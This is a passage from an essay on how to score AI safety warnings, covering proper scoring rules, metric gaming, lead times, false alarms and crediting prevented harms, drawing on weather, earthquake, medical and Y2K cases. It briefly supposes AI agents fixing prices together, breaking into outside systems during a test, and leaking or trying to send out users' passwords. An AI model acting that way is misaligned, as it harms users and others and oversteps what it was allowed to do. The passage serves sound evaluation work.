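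Nesting doesn't help with a harm that fits none of the levels, such as trading agents that learn to fix prices with one another. Any list will miss some harms, but a body can forecast how many. For example, it could give a 70% chance that at least three of the ten most serious AI incidents of 2027, as chosen by an outside panel, will match none of its entries. If eight matched none, readers would learn that the body's precise warnings, however accurate, covered only a small part of the danger.

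## How should early hits, late hits and false alarms be weighed?

Once a body's entries are precise enough to judge, a scorer can count its timely hits, late warnings, misses and false alarms. Turning those counts into a grade is harder, because a body that knows which measure will be used can improve its grade by changing how often it warns, without getting any better at spotting problems.

### Measures that a body can game

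The body in the first section's example warned in time of 20 of the 100 problems on its list, including 6 of the 10 that occurred. The table compares it with three bodies that need much less evidence, or none, to issue a warning.

| What the body warns of | Warnings in time | Timely hits | Sensitivity | Precision | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 problems it thinks likeliest | 20 | 6 | 60% | 30% | 82% |
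| Everything | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Only 3 problems it is nearly sure of | 3 | 2 | 20% | 67% | 91% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 90% |

Each of the other three beats the original body on at least one measure. The same problem arose in the 1880s, when an American forecaster named Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts and claimed that at least 95.6% were accurate. NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, points out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast no tornadoes.

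Reporting sensitivity and precision together makes gaming harder, but someone still has to decide whether 60% sensitivity with 30% precision is better than 20% sensitivity with 67% precision. If the bodies give probabilities, the scorer can postpone that decision and first assess how accurate the probabilities are.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, describes one that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, someone who honestly gives a fair die a 17% chance of landing on six scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards people for sounding too certain.

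The Brier score is proper. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The *logarithmic score*, which is also proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 10% therefore scores 2.30 if the event occurs and 0.11 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores. In this table, 10 of the 100 problems again occur.

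| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every problem | 0.730 | 2.083 |
| 10% for every problem | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 1% for every problem | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0% for every problem | 0.100 | Infinite |
| 30% for 20 problems and 5% for the other 80 | 0.080 | 0.281 |

A body that warns about everything does badly on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The scores differ more on a body that gives a 1% probability to harms that occur 10% of the time, in effect telling everyone not to worry about them. Its Brier score is only 9% worse than that of a body that says 10%, while its logarithmic score is 44% worse.

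The Brier score is lenient toward forecasts that are too low for rare events, because it depends on the absolute gap between the forecast and the true probability, and that gap is always small when the forecast for a rare event is too low. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 25% is too high but useful, and a forecast of 0% is wrong every time the event happens, yet 0% gets the better score (0.100 against 0.1125).

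Jewson would stop using the Brier score altogether. Serafini and colleagues say the choice should depend on the task, with the logarithmic score perhaps better for alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. That seems right for safety warnings. The Brier score is still useful for routine forecasts with mid-range probabilities, where the two scores seldom differ by much.

Under the logarithmic score, a body that calls an event impossible is permanently left with an infinitely bad score if the event happens. Limiting the penalty prevents this, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that a score that treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1% is no longer proper. A body that believed a disaster had a 1 in 2,000 chance would do better to say zero, because it would get the same penalty if the disaster happened and none if it didn't. Metaculus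 instead accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which avoids infinite scores but leaves no way to express a one-in-a-million risk.

Both scores also treat "yes" and "no" alike, which was one of Tetlock and Mellers's objections to scoring intelligence analysts this way. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a proper score for earthquake forecasters that treats them differently. A forecaster who gives an earthquake a probability of *q* scores 1 − *q*, and if an earthquake occurs, the natural logarithm of *q*, which is negative, is added. Suppose the true chance is one in a million. If no earthquake occurs, a forecaster who said one in ten scores 0.9, compared with almost 1 for saying one in a million. If one does occur, the further deduction is 2.3 for saying one in ten and 13.8 for saying one in a million. A false alarm can lower the score by at most 1, but there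 is no limit to how much a miss can lower it.

A proper score can still produce dishonest forecasts if forecasters choose their own questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Those are often the questions on which people most need advice. The remedy is to score each body on a list of questions that someone else has fixed, and to fill in any it skips with a forecast agreed beforehand, such as the base rate.

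Prizes can do similar damage. MacKay notes that when only the winner is rewarded, a forecaster in third place near the end of a contest should exaggerate and hope to be lucky. Comparing forecasters also needs care. Earthquake scientists have used a score that treats models' forecasts as bets against each other, but Serafini and colleagues proved that this score isn't proper when there are three or more models. If the other models' forecasts are too high on average, a model can beat a perfect forecast by forecasting too low. A funder that ranked safety bodies this way could end up rewarding whichever one disagreed most with the rest.

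### How early is early enough?

None of these scores accounts for how early a warning came. The simplest way to include this is to set a minimum lead time, equal to the time the audience needs to act. Suppose the body's six timely hits came 3, 10, 25, 40, 90 and 200 days before the evident date. A developer that needs 30 days to fix a model could have used three of them, so for that developer the body's sensitivity was 30%. A regulator that needs six months to issue a rule could have used only one.

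A 2019 competition to predict sepsis in intensive care used a more detailed scheme, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020). The scheme rewarded alarms from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after, with the highest reward at 6 hours before. It slightly penalized false alarms and alarms more than 12 hours early, and penalized failure to give an alarm more heavily as time passed. It then scaled the results so that a system that never gave an alarm scored 0 and the best possible system scored 1.

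At the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, algorithms with a high AUROC also tended to do well on the timed score (correlations of 0.79 and 0.84). At a third, whose data the competitors had never seen, the correlation was 0.05, so the AUROC was almost no help in identifying which algorithms gave useful warnings. Reyna and colleagues chose the timed score's rewards themselves, though, and say hospitals with other priorities could change them.

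Their scheme also suggests that late warnings should get no credit for foresight but should not score lower than silence. Otherwise a body that realized it was late would have a reason to say nothing, even if many people had still not noticed the problem.

A bonus for every extra month of lead time can reward indiscriminate warnings. Suppose a scorer gives two points per month of lead and subtracts one point per false alarm. The original body waits for evidence, and each of its six hits comes two months early, so it gains 24 points and loses 14, for a total of 10. Another body warns of all 100 problems on 1 January without knowing which will occur. Ten do, and they become evident six months later on average, so it gains 120 points and loses 90, for a total of 30. If the scorer caps the bonus at two months, because nobody needs longer to act, the second body gains at most 40 points and its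 total is −50 or lower.

Another approach is to score the probability a body has on record each day and average the scores, as Metaculus does. Early warnings then earn credit without a separate bonus. Suppose a problem becomes evident after 300 days of a 365-day period, and the remaining days count as zero. A body that raised its forecast from 10% to 80% after 120 days would have an average Brier score of 0.286. If it had waited until day 270, its score would be worse, at 0.602.

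Averaging a forecaster's score over only the days a question was open can reward exaggerated warnings. Suppose an AI agent has a 20% chance of breaking into an outside system on the first day of a ten-day test, and no chance after that. An honest forecaster says 20% on the first day, an exaggerator says 99%, and both say 0% on the rest. If a break-in closes the question and the scorer averages only the open days, the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.131 for the honest forecaster and 0.078 for the exaggerator. The exaggerator does better because the first day counts for the whole score if there is a break-in, but only a tenth of it if there isn't. If the scorer instead counts the closed days as zeros and always divides by ten, the honest forecaster scores better, 0.016 to 0.078.

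In most AI warnings, the harm could happen on any day before the deadline, but no one can be sure that it didn't happen until the deadline passes. Metaculus therefore fixes in advance how much each day counts toward the score. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that the rule on another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, was not proper, because in some cases people could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

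### How much of the time was the alarm on?

Many warnings are either on or off, with no probability. Earthquake scientists judge these with an error diagram, which plots the rate of missed earthquakes against the share of time under alarm (Molchan, 2008, *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*). The diagram can also include area, so that an alarm for all of California counts as more alarm than one for a single county. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) explains that random guesses fall along a straight line between two extremes, one with no alarms and every earthquake missed, the other with constant alarm and none missed.

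For the 100 problems, the scorer can count each problem's year as 1% of the total. If every warning stands for the whole year, the results are:

| What the body warns of | Share of the total under alarm | Problems missed | Problems that random alarms would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 problems it thinks likeliest | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only 3 problems it is nearly sure of | 3% | 80% | 97% |
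| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The body that warns of everything and the body that warns of nothing both sit exactly on the random line. The other two are below it. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) sets out a test by the seismologists Zechar and Jordan that shows how far luck could explain that. The test gives the chance that random alarms covering the same share would catch at least as many events. That chance is about 0.6% for the body with 20 warnings and about 3.5% for the one with three.

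Warnings that never expire also worsen a body's score on the diagram. If the first body had kept each of its 20 warnings open for only six months and still caught the same six problems, it would have had 10% of the total under alarm, and the chance of doing so well by luck would fall to about 1 in 6,800. American weather forecasters also track how long warnings stay open. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* covers the duration of warnings from 1986 to 2016, along with lead time, detections and false alarms.

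Counting every problem equally gives easy warnings too much credit. An alarm for a place with frequent earthquakes is more likely to succeed by chance, so seismologists often weight each area by its past earthquakes, which makes that alarm take up more of the total. Someone scoring AI warnings would likewise want a warning that some chatbot will give bad medical advice to take up more of the total than a warning of a new kind of attack. But Serafini and colleagues note that a credible reference model is hard to specify even for earthquakes. AI has only a few years of incidents and its systems keep changing, so the weights would be partly guesswork. The scorer should at least publish them before the period begins.

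### When is a false alarm worth it?

Whether 14 false alarms are too many for 6 hits depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a harm that would cause a loss of *L*. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the average loss without the precaution is *pL*, so the precaution is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

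Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work through the case of Aesop's shepherd boy. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false even if he did nothing wrong.

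Suppose three equally skilled bodies each assign a 30% probability to the same 20 problems and 5% to the other 80. Each harm would cost $1 million, but the bodies advise audiences that pay different prices for precautions. The table shows the total cost of precautions and unprevented harms.

| Cost of one precaution | Warn of all 100 | Warn of the likeliest 20 | Never warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000, such as an extra test | **$2.0 million** | $4.4 million | $10 million |
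| $200,000, such as a short delay | $20 million | **$8 million** | $10 million |
| $500,000, such as cancelling a product | $50 million | $14 million | **$10 million** |

The policy with the lowest total loss, shown in bold, differs in each row. A body whose audience can run a cheap test should warn of everything, even though only 10% of its warnings would be correct, while a body whose audience would have to cancel products should issue no warnings. Anyone who compared only their false alarms would call the first body alarmist and the second complacent, although the two agree about every risk.

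Earthquake alerts involve the same trade-off between missed alerts and false alarms. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, imagined a system that instantly had the size and position of every earthquake. Even with that information, shaking at any one spot is hard to predict. When the system sent alerts only for very strong expected shaking, and cases in which it rightly sent no alert were excluded, 63% of outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and the rest were false alarms. People who could tolerate false alarms did better with alerts for much weaker expected shaking.

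A scorer can avoid choosing one ratio by reporting results for many. Weather researchers do this with *relative economic value*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses it to compare the cost of relying on a forecast with the cost to someone who knows only the base rate and the cost with perfect foresight. If a precaution costs $100,000, the body's forecasts reduce the total cost from $10 million to $6 million, and perfect foresight would reduce it to $1 million, so the forecasts achieve 44% of the possible saving. But they save nothing for anyone whose ratio is below 5% or above 30%, because those people would do the same thing for all 100 problems with or without the forecasts.

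The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles. When *L* is enormous, the rule can also justify almost any false alarm. A precaution that costs $1 million against a loss of $1 trillion is worthwhile at a probability of one in a million, and no track record could show whether such a probability was right. A body that wants to defend its false alarms this way should state *C*, *L* and its probability when it issues the warning, because afterwards it could pick a loss large enough to justify any number of mistakes.

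### Crying wolf

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, though he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. Their accusation would be fair only if wolves came less often than he said. If a body issues 20 warnings and correctly gives each a 10% chance of coming true, there is a 12% chance that none will, so 20 false alarms in a row prove little. The chance of 50 in a row is only 0.5%, and after that many it would be reasonable to conclude that the body exaggerates.

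Even justified false alarms can do harm, because people may stop listening. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher share of false alarms, other things being equal. A typical increase in that share (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, but a high rate over time makes warnings less effective.

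Roulston and Smith calculated how this changes the best threshold for issuing a warning. In their simplest model, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster issues one, so few people respond if the forecaster warns at low probabilities. When precautions cost almost nothing, the ordinary rule is to warn at almost any probability, but in this model the best threshold is 58%. They note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The model is deliberately crude, and they say the real relationship between false alarms and obedience is poorly understood.

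They prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let each user decide how to respond. This suits AI warnings because developers and regulators usually have more time to consider a probability than people in a tornado's path. Forecasters also don't have to distort their forecasts to protect their reputations.

### Six out of ten

All of this assumes the scorer has enough cases, but there may be very few serious AI problems. The original body caught 6 of 10 problems, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity is roughly 31% to 83%. The more cautious method that Serafini and colleagues use for earthquakes gives 26% to 88%. Either way, the scorer can't tell whether the body usually misses problems or catches four in five. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within ten points would take about 90 problems that occurred, or a list of 900 at this base rate.

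The difference between two bodies' scores is also uncertain. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than about 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The body that said 30% or 5% and the rival that always said 10% typically differed by 0.1, but their scores of 0.080 and 0.090 differed by only 0.01. That gap is too small to show which is better, although the number of hits among the 20 warnings already made luck unlikely.

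Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to rank. Serafini and colleagues compare two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% probability of an earthquake and the other 0.033%. The data favor the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 do. Even if the higher forecast were exactly right, it would win only about one time in five, and most of the other results would be inconclusive. They recommend treating "no preference" as a proper result, which funders and journalists who want a ranking may find hard to accept.

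### Prophets chosen afterwards

After a major AI incident, people will look for whoever predicted it. Suppose 1,000 commentators each answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. About 31 will get all five right, and each will have a genuine, dated record that looks like foresight.

The effect is strong even when forecasters differ in skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Those with errors of about 10 points did worse on average, but their errors were scattered, and a few were lucky that their errors mostly leaned toward what happened.

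Aldous assumed that forecasters' errors are independent, but forecasters who read the same reports tend to make similar errors, which would leave fewer lucky outliers. When even the best forecasters in the simulation had errors of 15 points, the more accurate ones won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. That version is probably closer to AI forecasting, where nobody is likely to know the true probabilities.

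Choosing which events to examine can also make poor forecasters look skilled. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, recall that economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior ability. They then simulated a forecaster who always predicted far too high a value. Over all cases, this forecaster had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for one who made perfect use of the information. In the highest 5% of outcomes, the forecaster who always predicted too high had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Someone who always predicts catastrophe can therefore score well if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe.

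Grouping cases by what happened can also harm careful forecasters. Lerch and colleagues cite the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison over the lack of warning, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. To fix the statistical problem, Lerch and colleagues suggest grouping cases by what forecasters said instead. For AI, a scorer would look at every warning that gave a 30% chance or more, including those forgotten because nothing happened that year.

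The simplest way to check a forecaster's reputation is to ask for a second round of forecasts. If the 31 successful coin-tossers answered five new questions, about one would get them all right again, whereas people who were right 80% of the time would do so about a third of the time. Some forecasters do pass such a test. Aldous quotes a study of a large tournament whose organizers picked out the top performers each year, and those "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate over hundreds of new questions, two years in a row.

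## How can a warning be scored if someone acted on it?

People issue warnings to change outcomes, but the counts of hits and false alarms used so far are accurate only if warnings don't affect outcomes. If a developer acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the warning counts as a false alarm, just as a mistaken warning does. A body that persuades more developers to act would therefore have lower precision.

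Suppose an evaluator warns that a new coding agent will leak users' passwords. The developer limits which files the agent can read, releases it, and no leak follows. The evaluator's claim to have been right rests on four premises:

1. The warning gave the developer a reason to add the limit.
2. The developer added it because of the warning.
3. The limit was able to stop such leaks.
4. Without the limit, the agent would have leaked passwords.

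Documents and tests can often settle the first three. The claim fails if the agent would have been harmless without the limit, but nobody can observe whether it would have been.

A bad forecaster can use the same argument to excuse every failed warning. If the harm occurs, the forecaster can claim to have been right, and if it doesn't, the forecaster can say the precautions worked. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin observed that people who called for comprehensive repairs to fix the year 2000 computer problem ran little risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

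Suppose a scorer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. Assume also that a real danger is certain to cause an incident unless a precaution stops it. If no incident occurs and nobody took a precaution, the chance that the danger was real falls to zero. If someone took a precaution that stops 20% of such incidents, the chance falls to 17%, and if it stops 90%, to 47%. Even a perfect precaution leaves the chance at 50%. An effective precaution can therefore explain why no incident followed a warning, but support for the warning has to come from other evidence, because the lack of an incident never makes the danger more likely to have been real.

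### Treatment can make a good model look bad

Doctors have the same problem with models that predict illness. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would die. Treating the flagged patients saves 30 of those 40.

| | Staff do nothing | Staff treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 40 | 10 |
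| Deaths among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The model is equally good in both columns, but by every measure it looks much worse when it saves lives. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls this the "prediction paradox". Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) write that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

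Hospitals that respond by retraining the model can make it worse. The new data include patients who had alarming signs but survived, so the model learns that the signs are harmless. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. A safety body could make the same mistake if it dropped a warning sign after several apparent false alarms when developers had actually prevented the harm.

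A prediction can also look accurate because acting on it caused harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with failing lungs whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital denies a form of life support to patients below 10%, so the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. Similarly, a public warning that a safeguard is easy to evade may lead people to try evading it, and the warner should get no credit for foreseeing an incident that the warning caused.

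Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when each of these happens in a simple case with two groups of patients. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the high-risk group, a fall in the model's AUROC means the model helped, and a rise means it did harm. They also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing.

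### Four meanings of "risk"

One remedy is to state which treatment a prediction assumes. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The table gives the paper's ten-year estimates for a 50-year-old, and the right-hand column adapts each question to the coding agent.

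| Question about the patient | Estimate | Equivalent question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Will the patient die if nobody gets a transplant? | 59–62% | Will it leak passwords if the developer never adds the limit? |
| Will the patient die, given the usual chance of a transplant? | 43% | Will it leak passwords, whatever the developer does? |
| Will the patient die before getting a transplant? | 34% | Will it leak passwords before the developer adds the limit? |
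| Will the patient either die or get a transplant? | 95% | Will it either leak passwords or get the limit? |

All four answers can be correct at once. An evaluator who answers the first question with "60%" will look far too pessimistic to a scorer who checks that number against the second. Such confusion is common in medicine. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict deaths on dialysis. For five of them, the researchers didn't explain how they had handled transplants.

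Only the first question helps someone decide whether to act, and it is the hardest to answer. The researchers need records of everything that affected both who got a transplant and who died. If healthier patients are more likely to get transplants and the records don't show how healthy each patient was, transplants will look more effective than they are. AI developers who heed warnings may likewise be more careful in other ways, so a lack of incidents would not show that the warnings had helped.

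With enough data, researchers can make such estimates on a large scale. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied its models to 4 million people in Britain, and the best version's predicted risks differed from observed risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average. But no AI data set is nearly that large. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) also points out that once a patient has been treated, nobody can know how that patient would have fared without the treatment.

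Randomization needs fewer assumptions. A hospital could show staff the alerts for 50 of the 100 flagged patients, chosen at random, and hide the alerts for the other 50. In the example above, about 20 patients would die in the group with hidden alerts and 5 in the group with visible alerts. The first group's results show how accurate the alerts are, as a silent run would, and the difference between the groups shows how much the alerts reduce deaths. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that without data from such interventions, the usual measures mean little, depend on strong assumptions, or give only a best-case estimate.

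A safety body could limit randomization to its minor warnings. When it has more of these than developers can handle, some have to wait anyway. It could send equally urgent ones in random order, then compare what happens to the systems whose warnings went out early and late.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For most past warnings, nobody ran an experiment, but later research can sometimes show whether the danger was real. Hansen and Tickner (2013) used this approach in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting to an environmental or health risk. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

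Hansen and Tickner found that only four of 88 alleged false positives were real ones. In those four, American officials ordered a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, delayed food irradiation, planted extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, and tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one part of the risk, or the precaution had created a new risk. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced.

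The swine flu case shows how a scorer can reject the claim that a precaution worked. The government vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million Americans, and the feared epidemic did not come. Because about 160 million people were still unvaccinated, the vaccine is unlikely to be the reason.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of such a review but objected to how an earlier version was done. In Cox's view, it labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why so few false positives were found. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

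The review found 4 false positives among 88 cases, but that number would rise to about 33 if all the unsettled cases proved harmless. The review also excludes mistaken warnings that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Regulators made no mistake there, but anyone scoring the people who issued the warning would count it as a false alarm. And because the cases came from critics' lists of overreactions, 4 out of 88 is not the share of all warnings that were false. The review does show that a critic's list of false alarms needs checking as much as a body's list of successes.

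### The year 2000 problem

The agency's first report on early warnings, published in 2001, found no convincing false positives. It named the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, as a possible case to examine, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, electricity and transport. The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, and estimates of worldwide spending ran as high as $500 billion. When the date came, only minor faults occurred.

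John Koskinen, who coordinated the American response to Y2K, said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet outcome showed that the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor. Any forecaster whose warning did not come true could make this argument, but in this case it could be checked by comparing countries, which had prepared to very different degrees.

Quiggin points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and which repaired only critical systems. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses that had done little. He also argues that the evidence was available early. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Because no failures of critical systems were reported in 1999, he considers zero the best estimate for 2000, even without more repairs. That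 slightly overstates the case, since earlier repairs may have prevented failures in 1999.

The defenders reply that the unprepared countries were better prepared than they looked. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, wrote that late starters benefited from others' work. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but the price later fell to a few cents. After adjusting for the number of automated systems, the center found that spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it.

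*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of a US Senate special committee, judged the spending justified but called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries had made many repairs in the last two months, that multinational companies had helped their host countries, and that backup plans had worked better than expected. These explanations are plausible, but the committee offered them after its prediction had failed.

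The most useful evidence in the committee's report is about the chips built into equipment such as lifts and power plants. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. These tests directly measured the danger from the chips, so the repairs cannot explain the low rate.

A scorer should therefore divide Y2K into separate warnings. The warning about chips was badly exaggerated. The warning that unprepared countries would suffer widespread failures was mostly a false alarm, because several countries were nearly unprepared and did not suffer them. The warning that unrepaired business software would make errors was right. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, though the public had heard of almost none. It is still unknown whether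 the faults would have become a crisis without the repairs. Quiggin takes the early faults as evidence that most organizations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

### Writing a conditional warning

The Y2K dispute would have been easier to settle if the experts had said what would happen with and without repairs. They could have done this with *conditional warnings*, which predict a harm only if a stated condition is met. For the coding agent, such a warning might read: "If the developer releases this agent by 1 July 2027 without limiting which files it can read, there is a 40% chance of at least one confirmed password leak within six months of release."

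The evaluator should add a second forecast, say 5%, for a release with the limit. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much the evaluator expects the limit to help.

| What happens | Forecast without the limit (40%) | Forecast with the limit (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without the limit, and a leak follows | Timely hit, Brier score 0.36 | Void |
| Released without the limit, and no leak follows | False alarm, Brier score 0.16 | Void |
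| Released with the limit, and a leak follows | Void | Brier score 0.90 |
| Released with the limit, and no leak follows | Void | Brier score 0.0025 |
| Not released by 1 July | Void | Void |

If the developer heeds the warning, the 40% forecast is void and counts neither for nor against the evaluator. The scorer can still check the 5% forecast. The evaluator could also forecast the developer's choice. If it puts the chance of a release without the limit at 20%, its overall probability of a leak after release is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. A reader who saw only the 12% would not know how dangerous the agent would be without the limit.

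The entry must also cover the case where the developer acts on the warning partway through the period. Suppose the developer releases the agent without the limit and adds it two months later, before any leak. The scorer can't treat this as six leak-free months without the limit. If the risk is the same every day, a 40% chance of a leak over six months is about 16% over two. The scorer can use that figure if the entry says so beforehand.

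An organization's precision, the share of its scored warnings that count as hits, can change a lot depending on how the scorer treats void warnings (those that someone acted on). Suppose an organization issues 20 conditional warnings. Developers ignore 12, of which 4 come true, and act on the other 8, after which nothing happens. The organization's precision is 33% if the scorer leaves out the 8, 20% if the scorer counts them as false alarms, and 60% if the scorer counts them as hits.

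Leaving out void warnings is the fairest starting point, but it has two weaknesses. If developers act on the most convincing warnings, the remaining 12 are the weaker ones, and 33% understates the body's skill. A body can also choose conditions that will almost never be met, such as a release with no safeguards at all, to avoid ever being wrong. The scorer should publish the number of void warnings. It should also ask an outsider how likely each warning's condition is to be met when the body submits the warning.

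### Evidence about a failure that did not happen

Some warnings that are void because someone acted on them can still be checked. The best evidence usually comes from testing an unmodified copy of the system, as in the Y2K chip tests. If a copy without the limit added in response to the warning leaks passwords in 30 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the released version leaks them in none, the danger was real and the limit works. The tasks have to resemble normal use, because a tester who tries hard enough can make most systems fail.

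A test that finds no leaks is harder to interpret. If the copy leaks nothing in 1,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. An agent that does a million tasks a day could then leak up to 3,000 times a day.

Similar systems whose developers did not act can serve as a comparison, as Italy did in the Y2K dispute. The comparison is more informative with more systems. If each had a 40% chance of a leak, there would be a 22% chance that none of three leaked, but only a 0.6% chance that none of ten did. The scorer also has to check that the other developers did not quietly add the same limit.

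Near misses, such as an agent that tries to send out a password and is stopped by another control, show that the system will take most of the steps toward the harm, but not that the last barrier would have failed. The entry should define a near miss in advance, or almost any odd behaviour will qualify afterwards.

The developer's own records can show whether the warning changed anything, but not whether the agent would have leaked passwords without the limit. The case that the warning mattered is strong if a February release plan lacks the limit, the warning comes in March, and a revised plan in April adds the limit and cites the warning. If the limit was already in the February plan, the warning prevented nothing. Statements made after the decision are weaker evidence, since a developer may want to seem responsive or to claim the idea as its own.

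### A rule for auditors

An auditor should count a prevented event as a hit only if the warner can show all of the following:

1. It gave the developer a dated warning that named the failure and the condition, before the problem was evident and before the developer decided to act.
2. Records from the time show that the developer changed its plans because of the warning.
3. The change was able to prevent the named failure.
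4. An unmodified copy failed in that way under normal conditions, or closely similar systems did so in use.

People with no stake in the result should judge the evidence, using the tests specified in the entry. The auditor should list these cases as "prevented hits", separately from problems that occurred.

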